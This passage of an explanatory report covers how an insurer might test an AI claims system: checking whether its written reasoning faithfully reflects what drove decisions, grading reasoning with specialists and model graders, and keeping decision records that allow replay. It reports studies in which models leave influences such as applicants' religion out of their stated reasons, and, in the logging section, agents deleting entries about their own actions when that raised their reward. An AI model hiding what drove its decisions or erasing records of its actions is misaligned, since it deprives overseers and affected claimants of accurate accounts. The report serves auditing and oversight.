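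The evaluator should also put the cue where it would appear in practice. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leaning, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. All 15 were less likely to record that they were tailoring the answer when the same words came from the tool, with drops of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool for only seven of them. The insurer's system gets most of its evidence through a search tool, so testing it with the note typed into the prompt would probably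 overstate the acknowledgement rate.

### Unmentioned influences on real kinds of decision

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, mostly from 2025, on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, which are closer to claims handling than exam questions with planted answers are. The researchers had a language model read 30 applications of each kind and suggest attributes that might sway a decision. For each attribute, they wrote two versions of every application, one that emphasised it and one that removed or reversed it, and compared the decisions. If the attribute makes no difference, about as many decisions should flip in one direction as in the other. The researchers looked for a clear imbalance, then checked how often the reasons given for the flipped decisions cited the attribute.

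In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 93 loans. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the applicant's religion changed the decision. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, an inconsistency that a reader could not have detected from either explanation alone.

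Arcuschin and colleagues counted an attribute as cited even when the model dismissed it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, described demographic details in loan applications as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If changing the attribute changes the decision, such a remark is more misleading than not mentioning the attribute at all, so the insurer should count these cases separately.

The researchers checked their method by planting 40 hidden preferences in a model's instructions, and it found 34 of them. But it can only find influences that a person or a model has chosen to vary. If nobody suspects that the system treats scanned forms differently from typed ones, no test will include that comparison, and the tests will miss any such difference even if the acknowledgement rate for the sales note is perfect.

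### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that cue tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since a short text can't include everything in a model's computation. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a cue test passed other tests of faithfulness. Larger computing budgets also raised the share of hints that models mentioned, to as much as 90% in some settings.

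They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning without appearing in it. In the loan example, the sentence about religion may have led the model to describe the debts more harshly, and that description may have led it to reject the loan. The reasoning would then have caused the decision, but a reader still wouldn't know that the sentence about religion had influenced it.

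An explanation that omits something that influenced the decision may be incomplete rather than false. This distinction matters less to an insurer that wants to know whether notes from the sales department influence its claims decisions, because an incomplete explanation hides that influence just as well as a false one.

### Stopping the reasoning early

If the system writes its reasoning before its decision, the evaluator can cut the reasoning off at different points and ask for the decision immediately. Datta, Zhao and colleagues did this with five small open models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (April 2026). They cut each complete reasoning text before the first sentence, after the first, after the second and so on. At every cut they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and made the model answer. They could then see when the answer to each question last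 changed.

| Task | Cases in which the answer never changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Problems with numerical answers | 8–31% |

The researchers report that Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries overall. It wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. For these figures, the researchers ignored brief switches, because models often changed their answer for a sentence or two and then changed it back. On three much harder tests, 32% to 67% of the reasoning still came after the final change.

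Larger models show a similar difference between tasks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and early stopping on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from the model's internal activity long before the text revealed it. On hard questions with several steps, the models appeared to work out the answer as they wrote. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not reproduce the early signal in a 7-billion-parameter model, though it used a weaker probe. That probe mostly detected the option the model was about to mention, which often wasn't its final answer. Early stopping is less prone to this error because it makes the model commit to an answer.

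Deciding whether to refer or close a claim is more like choosing a tool than doing arithmetic, so the insurer's system may well decide most claims before it writes anything. Suppose that, for 850 of 1,000 claims, its decision without any reasoning matches its final decision and stays the same wherever the reasoning is cut off. For those claims, the test provides no evidence that the written reasoning changed the decision. For the other 150, the evaluator can look at the sentence just before the decision last changed. If that sentence usually concerns the medical evidence, the explanation has some support.

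Stated reasons can be true even when the decision was made early. An experienced claims handler may recognise a serious injury at once and then explain accurately which signs showed it. Later reasoning can also be useful even if the answer stays the same, since it might have caught a mistake. When Datta and colleagues used a probe to stop the reasoning early, they saved about 500 tokens per query but lost up to 2% in accuracy. The test also forces the model to answer before it would normally have finished reasoning, so the forced answer may not reflect a decision it had already reached.

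### Altering a step

In an edit test, the evaluator changes the reasoning but not the file. Young describes an early example by Lanham and colleagues, who shortened, paraphrased and inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Suppose the insurer takes 100 referred claims in which the system wrote that a letter reports a fracture. The evaluator changes that sentence to "the letter reports no fracture", deletes everything after it and lets the system continue. The results might be:

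| What the system does next | Claims |
|---|---|
| Closes the claim | 55 |
| Corrects the sentence from the letter and refers the claim | 30 |
| Refers the claim without correcting the sentence | 15 |

In the 55 closed claims, the decision depended on the written step. The 30 corrections are harder to classify because the step may have mattered, but the system also checked it against the file, as a careful person would. In the last 15, the step probably had little influence, unless the file contained another good reason for referral. The evaluator should also change an unimportant sentence, such as one about the claimant's address, to check that the system doesn't close claims whenever the text is edited.

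Even if all 100 decisions followed the edit, the explanations could still be incomplete, because the test shows that the decision depends on the text but not why the system wrote that text. If a note from the sales department made the system overlook a fracture, every later step might follow logically from that oversight. To run the test, the evaluator needs the full reasoning and a way to insert the edited version. Neither this test nor early stopping is possible in the same form with a commercial model that shows only a summary of its reasoning.

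### Comparing the reasons with a second model's

The evaluator can also give a second model the file and the decision, without the system's reasons, and ask it to explain the decision. The second model has no information about how the system decided, so if specialists find its explanations just as convincing, the persuasiveness of the system's own explanations isn't evidence that they are faithful. Wang recommends comparisons of this kind, including ones in which the experimenter swaps the outcome. If the second model can produce equally convincing arguments for closing the same claims, persuasive reasons are even weaker evidence.

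A more informative comparison tests what each explanation predicts. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do when someone edits the input. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. One explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. If so, changing the names should prevent the mistake. When the researchers replaced them with "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

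The insurer could ask people to predict how the system will respond to edited claims. Suppose they are right 60% of the time with the file and decision alone, 70% when they also have the second model's explanation, and 71% when they have the system's own explanation instead. The system's explanations are then hardly more useful for predicting its decisions than the second model's. If the system's explanations raised the figure to 85%, they would contain information missing from the second model's.

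A tie can occur even when the system's reasons are faithful. When a file contains an obvious fracture, both models' explanations will include it, and both may be right. The comparison therefore works best on claims where the likely cause isn't the obvious one, such as those where the sales note changed the decision.

Looking inside the model may not spare evaluators this work. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, then asked it to predict the effect of edits. None of the tools improved on the agent's predictions from the transcript alone. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

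### Using reasons that may not be faithful

Unfaithful reasons can still be useful as arguments. A specialist can check whether the letter reports a fracture, whether the policy covers it, and whether a referral follows. If the system misread the letter, this check may reveal the mistake, whatever caused the decision. The specialist may also learn of a relevant clause that nobody had noticed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recommends still using reasoning text for communication and monitoring, but treating any claim that it explains the model as unproven until someone tests that claim.

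An auditor who treats the same text as a record of what caused the decision can do harm. Suppose the insurer investigates the 90 claims in which the sales note affected the decision but the memo did not mention it. The memos all mention weak medical evidence, so the auditor rewrites the medical instructions, and the notes keep changing decisions. A claimant who relies on the memo may pay for another medical report that makes no difference.

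The auditor also cannot use the 25% acknowledgement rate to tell whether the explanation for one disputed claim is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) compared eleven methods for judging individual explanations and found the task harder in fields that require a lot of knowledge and with more advanced models. The insurer can instead rerun the disputed file many times with and without the note suspected of influencing the decision. If the system closes the claim in 18 of 20 runs with the note and 3 of 20 without it, the note clearly affects the decision, even if no memo mentions it.

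Training may help only partly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), models learned to predict which factors had influenced them, and the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66. The models still struggled to mention those factors when asked to explain their decisions.

There is also no definitive measure to check these tests against. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes the existing measures as proxies and recommends using several. The insurer should give most weight to faults that more than one test reveals. For example, a note might change decisions but rarely appear in the stated reasons, and when it is present, editing the medical argument might not change the decision.

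An evaluator can search for influences that nobody has thought of by removing everything the explanation doesn't mention. *A Removal Based Approach* uses removal to improve explanations, so that unmentioned factors can no longer affect the answer. The insurer could use the same idea as a test. If the memo cites only the medical letter and one policy clause, the evaluator gives the system a file with just those two items. If the decision changes, something else in the original file mattered. But the missing item may have been ordinary context, such as the date of the accident, and the evaluator still has to find out which item it was. The test also can't detect a preference that the model learned in training and applies to every file, because that preference isn't in the file.

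## Grading written reasoning with experts and models

A memo can be a sound argument for a decision even if something else drove the decision. Grading the argument requires reading the memo alongside the file. The insurer's specialists can do this well but slowly, so evaluators often use a second language model, which they must also test.

### What a reader can judge from the text

A memo on the claimant with the sore back should pick out the facts that matter, such as the fractured vertebra and the claimant's return to heavy lifting. It should weigh alternative explanations, for example that the fracture is older than the accident, and apply the policy correctly, including any clause that excludes accidents at work. If the radiologist wrote "possible fracture", the conclusion should reflect that doubt. The conclusion should also follow from the rest of the memo.

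The simplest way to grade a memo on these five points is to give it one overall rating. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, a 2026 paper, law professors judged each answer as a whole and placed it in one of four bands, from Excellent (75 to 100 points) to Poor (41 or below). An overall rating is quick to give, but a developer who learns only that a memo is "Adequate" doesn't know what to fix.

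A step-by-step check compares the memo with a list of steps that experts consider necessary. It shows which steps are missing, but a valid argument that uses different steps can lose marks.

A rubric with described levels scores each aspect separately and spells out what earns each score. The insurer's might look like this:

| Aspect | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Considers only one explanation | Names another but gives no reason for rejecting it | Tests each plausible explanation against the file |
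| Rules | Omits or misreads the governing clause | Cites the right clause but misses an exception | Applies the clause and its exceptions to the facts |
| Uncertainty | Ignores doubts in the file | Mentions a doubt, then concludes as if it didn't exist | States a conclusion no stronger than the evidence |

The score descriptions make it more likely that two graders mean the same thing by a 2. Writing them takes work, and graders may still disagree about whether an alternative was plausible enough to need testing.

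### Instruments from medicine and law

*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* sets out in full REACT-AI, a rubric of this kind for medical reasoning. It has 13 items in four domains: gathering data, interpreting it, managing the patient, and reflecting on one's own reasoning. Graders score each item from 1 to 3. Each domain's score is the average of its items, so the domain with four items counts no more than those with three. The domain scores add up to a total between 4 and 12. The scores cover only the visible reasoning, not whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

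The researchers plan to compare six models, each with and without extended reasoning, with medical students and experienced clinicians. They expect results in winter 2027, so nobody yet knows how well REACT-AI works. They wrote seven cases and dropped two because their panel could not agree unanimously on an ideal answer. This gives the graders a clear standard, but it may also make REACT-AI look better than it is, because it removes the kind of case on which good clinicians differ.

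Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, tested a step-by-step check on 500 difficult medical questions. Physicians wrote out the reasoning steps for each question. A grading model, GPT-4o-mini, then received the question, a model's full explanation and one expert step at a time, and judged whether the explanation supported that step. The score is

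reasoning score = expert steps supported / all expert steps

so an explanation that supports six of eight steps scores 0.75.

Across the 12 models tested, these scores had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.87 with those of human experts. When the grading model chose the necessary steps itself, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. Its average scores were also far too high, ranging from 0.82 to 0.91, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 for the experts. With the expert steps, grading took about 52 minutes and cost 80 cents, compared with about 62 hours for the experts.

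The formula only counts the expert steps that are present, so an explanation can contain all of them plus a dangerous falsehood and still score 1. One of the grader's errors was giving credit for reasoning that the model had considered and later rejected.

REACT-AI, by contrast, will not show its model graders a reference answer, because the researchers fear it would pull scores upward. But in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, scores were inflated when the grader lacked a reference. That grader, GPT-4o-mini, is small and old, and REACT-AI's written levels may give its stronger graders enough guidance. Until there are results, an insurer would be safer giving the grader a specialist's list of steps.

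*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) presents LEGIT, which arranges the issues in a court case as a tree. Graders check whether the reasoning covers each issue and resolves it correctly. This method would suit a claim where the main question (does the policy cover the injury?) depends on smaller ones (did the accident happen at work?). Lawyers who used LEGIT agreed closely with each other. A model grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was more lenient because it accepted legal concepts that were similar but not identical to the correct ones. Model graders agreed less closely when they gave a single overall rating, even when they were given the court's judgment.

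### Agreement beyond chance

If two specialists rarely give a memo the same score, a model can't be said to match "the specialists". But the share of memos on which they agree can mislead, because two people who call nearly everything sound will agree most of the time without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here is how two specialists might grade 100 memos:

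| | Second specialist: sound | Second specialist: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| First specialist: sound | 80 | 7 |
| First specialist: unsound | 7 | 6 |

The two specialists agree on 86 of the 100 memos. Each calls 87% of the memos sound, so they would agree by chance on 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13, or about 77%. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77), which is 0.38 when calculated from unrounded figures. This low kappa reflects a real problem, because each specialist calls 13 memos unsound but they agree on only six.

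Kappa also depends on the mix of sound and unsound memos. If the specialists had agreed on 43 sound and 43 unsound memos and disagreed on the other 14, with each calling seven of those sound, they would still have agreed on 86, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72. An evaluator should therefore report the full table along with kappa.

Expert ratings of reasoning can vary a good deal. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, had models predict whether hospital patients would die during their stay or return within 30 days, and asked five clinicians to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. The table gives the average score, with Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) in brackets:

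| Prediction and source | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, from structured records | 3.41 (0.79) | 4.14 (0.26) | 4.03 (0.57) |
| Readmission, from structured records | 3.60 (0.41) | 4.30 (0.67) | 4.05 (0.35) |
| Death, from discharge notes | 4.30 (0.59) | 4.60 (0.37) | 4.65 (0.43) |
| Readmission, from discharge notes | 2.80 (0.72) | 3.93 (0.55) | 3.13 (0.66) |

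The lowest kappa, 0.26, is for scores clustered around 4, which makes chance agreement high. Clustering explains only part of the variation, since the readmission scores were almost as tightly clustered and had a kappa of 0.67. Ordinary Fleiss' kappa also treats the difference between a 4 and a 5 the same as the difference between a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa suits a rating scale better because it gives partial credit for near misses.

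These figures are rough. Each clinician rated 20 of the 100 cases, so at most half of the cases could have had a second rater. The clinicians also knew each patient's outcome, which probably affected their ratings, as it did in the experiments on outcome bias.

Experts agree more easily when the task is narrower. In *EngTrace* (2025), three engineers sorted 137 wrong answers by type of error and reached a kappa of 0.91. The insurer might get more consistent grades by asking graders which errors from a list the memo contains than by asking how good it is.

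### Right answers with faulty reasoning, and the reverse

The clinicians in *ClinicRealm* also marked errors in the models' explanations. Two or three of the 39 correct predictions had an explanation with faulty logic or unwarranted confidence. Wrong predictions with no marked errors in the explanation were much more common. The models wrongly predicted death or readmission in 60 cases, and in at least 33 of those the clinicians marked none of the five kinds of error on their list. Some of these predictions may have been sound estimates of a high risk that didn't materialise.

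Faulty reasoning behind right answers is more frequent in other studies, though the figures depend on the model and on what counts as a fault. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three small models. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to examine one model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Correct solutions averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal to the argument, while wrong solutions averaged 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. Both studies relied on automated grading, so some of the reported defects may be grading errors.

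A single bad step can lead to a wrong answer even when the rest of the reasoning is sound. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) had a clinician read the reasoning behind DeepSeek-R1's seven wrong answers to 100 medical questions. In one, the model correctly identified that a blocked artery was cutting off the blood supply to a patient's leg, along with the likely cause and the urgency. It then chose surgery, when the next step should have been a heparin drip to stop further clotting. An insurer that saw only the wrong answer might retrain the model to recognise the condition, even though it could already do so.

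Models can also rank differently on the two measures. Among the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3 had the most correct answers (69%), but MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score (0.76) with only 38% of its answers correct. Perhaps o3 reasoned well but wrote little of it down. Graders can score only written reasoning, so the insurer should tell every system how much explanation to give before comparing them.

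### Checking a model grader against specialists

Before using a model as a grader, the insurer needs a sample of memos that at least two specialists have scored independently. Neither the specialists nor the model should know how a claim turned out or which system wrote the memo. The sample should include many bad memos, for the reason shown in the kappa example.

The evaluator should measure agreement, not just correlation. If the specialists give three memos 1, 2 and 3 on a five-point scale and the model gives them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect even though the scores never match. The REACT-AI protocol will allow a model grader only if its weighted kappa with human experts is at least 0.60 and its intraclass correlation, which falls when one grader is consistently more generous, is above 0.75. Any item that fails goes back to human graders. This standard is demanding, since human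 raters reached a weighted kappa of only 0.56 on the instrument from which REACT-AI derives.

The evaluator should also examine cases where graders disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) used a scale that separates the correctness of a legal conclusion from the quality of the reasoning. On one answer about partnership law, three model graders treated the conclusion as close enough to the right one, while two human graders marked it wrong but gave credit for good reasoning. The models' leniency would be unacceptable to an insurer if the error meant paying the wrong party.

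### Planting errors in the reasoning

On ordinary memos, a grader that checks only whether the conclusion is right will usually give the same verdict as one that checks the steps, so agreement on those memos doesn't show that the grader checks the steps. To tell the difference, the evaluator can put errors in the reasoning and leave the conclusion unchanged.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, did this with 720 correct mathematics solutions and three open models as graders. The instructions told the graders to put a strong emphasis on the reasoning. These are the shares of solutions that each grader accepted:

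| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference. Two of the graders also accepted a wrong answer more often when the same wrong number appeared throughout the reasoning, although that version contained more errors. Nobody checked each edited number by hand, so some may have been in lines that hardly mattered, but that can't explain the result in the last row.

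Stronger models do better but have the same weakness. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) planted flaws, such as a missing step or a circular argument, in mathematics solutions that still ended with the right answer. Claude Fable 5 accepted 17% of the flawed solutions as flawless and GPT-5 accepted 48%, although both could solve nearly all the problems. In a separate test, 195 members of the public graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly, not far below the 80.8% of problems they could solve. They were given only problems from the easier set, so the comparison with the models somewhat favours them.

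The models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answer matched, and then missed the flaw or made up a justification for it. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that relied on an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. The solution did express the relationship in words, so a lenient teacher might have done the same. Sun and colleagues showed more directly that the answer was influencing the grade for the reasoning in open models. When they replaced the internal activity produced by a right answer with that produced by a wrong one, many verdicts flipped.

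The insurer could run an equivalent test by taking 100 memos that specialists consider sound and changing one decisive fact in each, such as the policy's start date, while keeping the decision. The grader's score for that aspect should fall. The insurer might also have the grader score the facts and rules before seeing the decision, though a capable model may infer it anyway.

### Length, fluency and order

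A grader may also respond to how a memo is written. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding an irrelevant passage to economics exam questions cut the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%, but the explanations were just as coherent. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that 14 model graders rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers included a plausible explanation. The effect was larger for open models, but two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became stricter.

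Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared how two graders from 2024 and five from 2026 chose the better of two answers. The researchers made changes that should not affect the choice and counted only the verdict changes beyond those that occurred when they repeated the same prompt.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older graders, and at most 6% for the new ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, which is the bias evaluators used to worry about, but all five of the 2026 models tended to turn against a better answer once it was padded. An emotional tone and invented citations still affected the new graders' verdicts as much as they had the older graders', although marking an answer down for a fake citation may be good judgement. The insurer should pad both good and bad memos, because if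 it padded only bad ones, a grader that marks down long answers would look accurate.

Some graders' verdicts still depend on the order of the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Evaluators can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote repeats, so adding more graders helps less than it seems. Models may also favour text from their own family, so no model should grade its own developer's system.

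Cheaper graders need to be used with particular care. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models and gave more consistent verdicts, but all eight were sensitive to the order of the answers.

### Expertise that is hard to put into words

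Some people object to grading written reasoning at all, because experts often reach good decisions in ways they can't describe. A doctor who has seen hundreds of similar patients may recognise a condition at once. Moëll and colleagues explain that clinicians combine this fast recognition with slower analysis and switch between the two. A rubric that rewards listing alternatives and stating doubts could give an articulate novice a higher score than a terse specialist who is right more often.

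REACT-AI partly allows for this by not showing the rubric to the clinicians who will provide the expert answers, because anyone who knew that it rewards reflection would write more of it. If these clinicians score poorly on reflection, readers will have to decide whether the clinicians reasoned badly or just didn't write down what they thought.

An insurer can run a similar check by asking its best specialists, chosen for their record on past claims, to write memos as they usually would. It then mixes these with the system's memos and has other specialists grade them all. If the best specialists get low scores, the rubric is probably rewarding presentation, and the insurer should rewrite the levels or drop the items responsible.

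The objection, like the case for judging systems by results alone, is strongest where results are plentiful, which is rare with insurance claims. Where results are scarce, a rubric can fairly mark down a memo that doesn't give the next reader enough information to find a mistake, though the memo still doesn't have to describe how the idea arose.

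## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

In March the insurer's system closes a claim for a sore back without a specialist's review, and in December the claimant complains. By then the insurer has rewritten its instructions, the supplier has replaced the model, and the file contains a surgeon's report that nobody had in March. The insurer can find out what went wrong only if it kept a decision record, the stored data that lets someone reconstruct one decision later.

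### What the record must hold

The record needs everything that could have changed the decision, in the form it had at the time. For the back injury, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Claim 4471, decision 1, 3 March 2026 |
| File as the system saw it | 52 pages, copied at 09:14:02 |
| Documents retrieved | Claim form (version 1), doctor's note (version 2), motor policy (January 2026 edition) |
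| Model | Supplier's dated version and server fingerprint |
| Instructions | Version 14, stored in full |
| Settings | Temperature 0, seed 7, reasoning on |
| Tool calls | Two searches and one policy lookup, each with its query, result and time |
| Stated probability of needing review | 6% |
| Costs and threshold | Needless review 1, missed review 10, threshold 9.1%, set by the head of claims on 12 January |
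| System's action | Close without review, 09:14:31 |
| Stated reasons | Memo, stored in full |
| Human review | Handler 23 opened the memo at 11:02:10, did not open the file, approved at 11:02:24, changed nothing |
| Result | Claim closed 11:02:25, letter sent 4 March |

An investigator could find two faults here within minutes. Page 40 of the copy of the file has the radiologist's letter about a fractured vertebra, but the search tool never returned it, so the model estimated the risk without that letter. The handler approved the closure after 14 seconds. If the insurer had kept only the memo and the action, the investigator would have found a reasonable argument about a minor strain and might have blamed the model.

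Some of these entries are easy to get wrong. The insurer revises its motor policy every January, so the record needs the edition as well as the title. It should also include a hash, a short code computed from the document's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. For the model, the record needs more than the public name. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns its customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. The insurer should store the two fields OpenAI offers to help track such changes: a seed, which controls the random choices, and a fingerprint of the system that answered. It should also record the threshold that applied that day, because otherwise nobody can tell whether closing a claim at 6% followed the rules.

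Organisations are most likely to leave out the entry on human review. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss many serious failures, because these arise in how people delegate to the system and oversee it. A record showing only that handler 23 approved the closure would suggest that a person had checked it, whether or not anyone had.

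*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents also log reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The insurer should keep this reasoning but label it as the system's own account, since the stated reasons may not be the ones that decided the case. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the work of software agents, treats anything an agent reports about itself as a claim until independent evidence confirms it. For example, if the memo states that the model checked the exclusion for accidents at work, the tool calls should show that it opened that clause.

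### Testing completeness

Completeness is the share of required fields that are present. It can be high even when many records are missing a field. If each record has 20 required fields, each present 98% of the time, and fields go missing independently, only about 67% of records (0.98²⁰) have every field. The evaluator should also report the share of records that are complete and list the fields most often missing.

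A decision also passes through several stages, which often keep separate logs. At the insurer these might be intake, document search, the model, the rule that applies the threshold, and human review. If each stage keeps 95% of its records and the losses are independent, the share of decisions that someone can trace from end to end is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

Real losses may not be independent. If one outage wipes the same 5% of decisions from all five logs, 95% remain traceable, but if each log loses 5% with no overlap, only 75% do. The evaluator should measure the traceable share directly by picking decisions at random and trying to follow each one through all five logs.

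This also tests whether the logs share a decision number. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that existing methods record an agent's own steps in detail but its interactions with other agents and components less consistently. All five stages may have kept records of claim 4471 that nobody can join up because they lack a shared number.

A missing record is harder to notice than a blank field in an existing one. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) reports that AI agents have deleted entries about their own actions, both when asked to and, unprompted, when doing so raised their reward. Ordinary logging software also loses entries by accident. The insurer can check for missing entries by comparing the decision log with a separate record of results. If the claims ledger shows 1,000 decisions and the decision log has 983, 17 decisions are missing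 from the log.

Without such a ledger, the evaluator can use the overlap between two incomplete logs to estimate how many actions are missing from both, much as the insurer estimated how many items of evidence its two specialists had missed. Suppose one log contains 90 actions, another contains 80, and 72 appear in both. The estimated total is 90 × 80/72 = 100, and the logs contain 98 between them, so about two actions are missing from both.

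This calculation assumes that the logs lose entries independently of each other and of the action recorded. In the paper's tests, the estimated range included the true number about 95% of the time when entries had exact identifiers, but only 19% of the time when the chance of losing an entry depended on the action. In one set of 277 runs, a range based on two logs alone included the true number in 10, and the missing actions could be counted only with a record of the end state. The insurer should therefore rely on the ledger where it can.

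### Testing reconstruction

A record can have every field and still be unusable. In a reconstruction test, the evaluator gives the record to someone who had no part in the decision and cannot question the staff or the system. This person retells the decision and then answers fixed questions, such as which documents the system opened, whether its action followed from the probability it gave, and what the handler had seen before approving. The evaluator checks the answers against notes an observer took during the decision.

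Suppose the outsider answers 12 questions about each of 50 records. Of the 600 answers, 510 are right, 60 are "the record does not show this", and 30 are wrong. The insurer can use the 60 gaps to decide which fields to add. The 30 errors are more worrying, because an investigator would have acted on them. They often come from ambiguous entries, such as a time without a time zone or "approved" without saying what was approved.

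*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) measured something similar in AI agents that develop trading strategies. The researchers gave a language model 44 run records in three forms and asked it to find particular pieces of evidence, with the same number of lookups each time.

| Form of the record | Requested evidence found | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files arranged by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
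| The same files without the arrangement | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The first two forms contained the same files, so the difference came from the arrangement. A patient human investigator with no limit on lookups would probably find more than 43% in the unarranged files. The records also came from the researchers' own system, which is likely to be tidier than a claims department's. Still, an insurer that saves everything into one folder should not assume anyone could reconstruct a decision from it.

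### Testing replay

In a replay test, the evaluator reruns the decision with the recorded inputs, documents, instructions and settings, and counts how often the result agrees with the original. The evaluator needs to define what counts as agreement. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that an agent investigating a transaction may reach the same decision through a different sequence of tool calls, so it compares the decision and the tool calls separately. It also checks whether the evidence available in each run supports the output.

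*LLM Output Drift* (2025) separates changes of fact from changes of wording. Two outputs differ in fact if they cite different sources or if any number differs after formatting is standardized. An insurer can tolerate a memo that rephrases a sentence, but not one that changes a $1.00 million loss to $1.05 million. The paper also reports a margin of error with every agreement rate. For example, if 188 of 200 replayed claims end in the same action, the agreement rate is 94%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 97%.

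Many of the 12 changed decisions will probably be close to the threshold. If the estimated probability is 8% in one run and 10% in the next, the action changes even though the estimate has barely moved, so the evaluator should record the probability from each run as well as the action. One replay is too few for a disputed claim. If the system closes claim 4471 in 19 of 20 replays, the March decision was typical, but if it closes the claim in only 11, the outcome depended largely on chance.

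A repeatable system may still be inaccurate. A survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), reports that *Replayable Financial Agents* reran agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. Leading models repeated themselves 50% to 96% of the time, and no model was both highly repeatable and accurate. The survey may describe an earlier version of the study, since it mentions three tasks and the current text has two.

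A full replay is possible only while the old model still exists. If the supplier has withdrawn it, the insurer can still rerun its own software on the model's saved output, for example to check that the threshold rule closes a claim at 6%. The 44 successful replays in *Reliable Before Profitable* were partly of this kind, because they reused the saved proposal of the model that judged each strategy. They show that the researchers could repeat the later steps, but not whether the model would have made the same proposal again.

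### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A language model usually picks each token at random, favoring more likely tokens. Fixing the seed makes these random choices repeat, and setting the temperature to 0 removes them, because the model then always picks the most likely token. Small differences between outputs remain even with these settings, though many people expect identical outputs.

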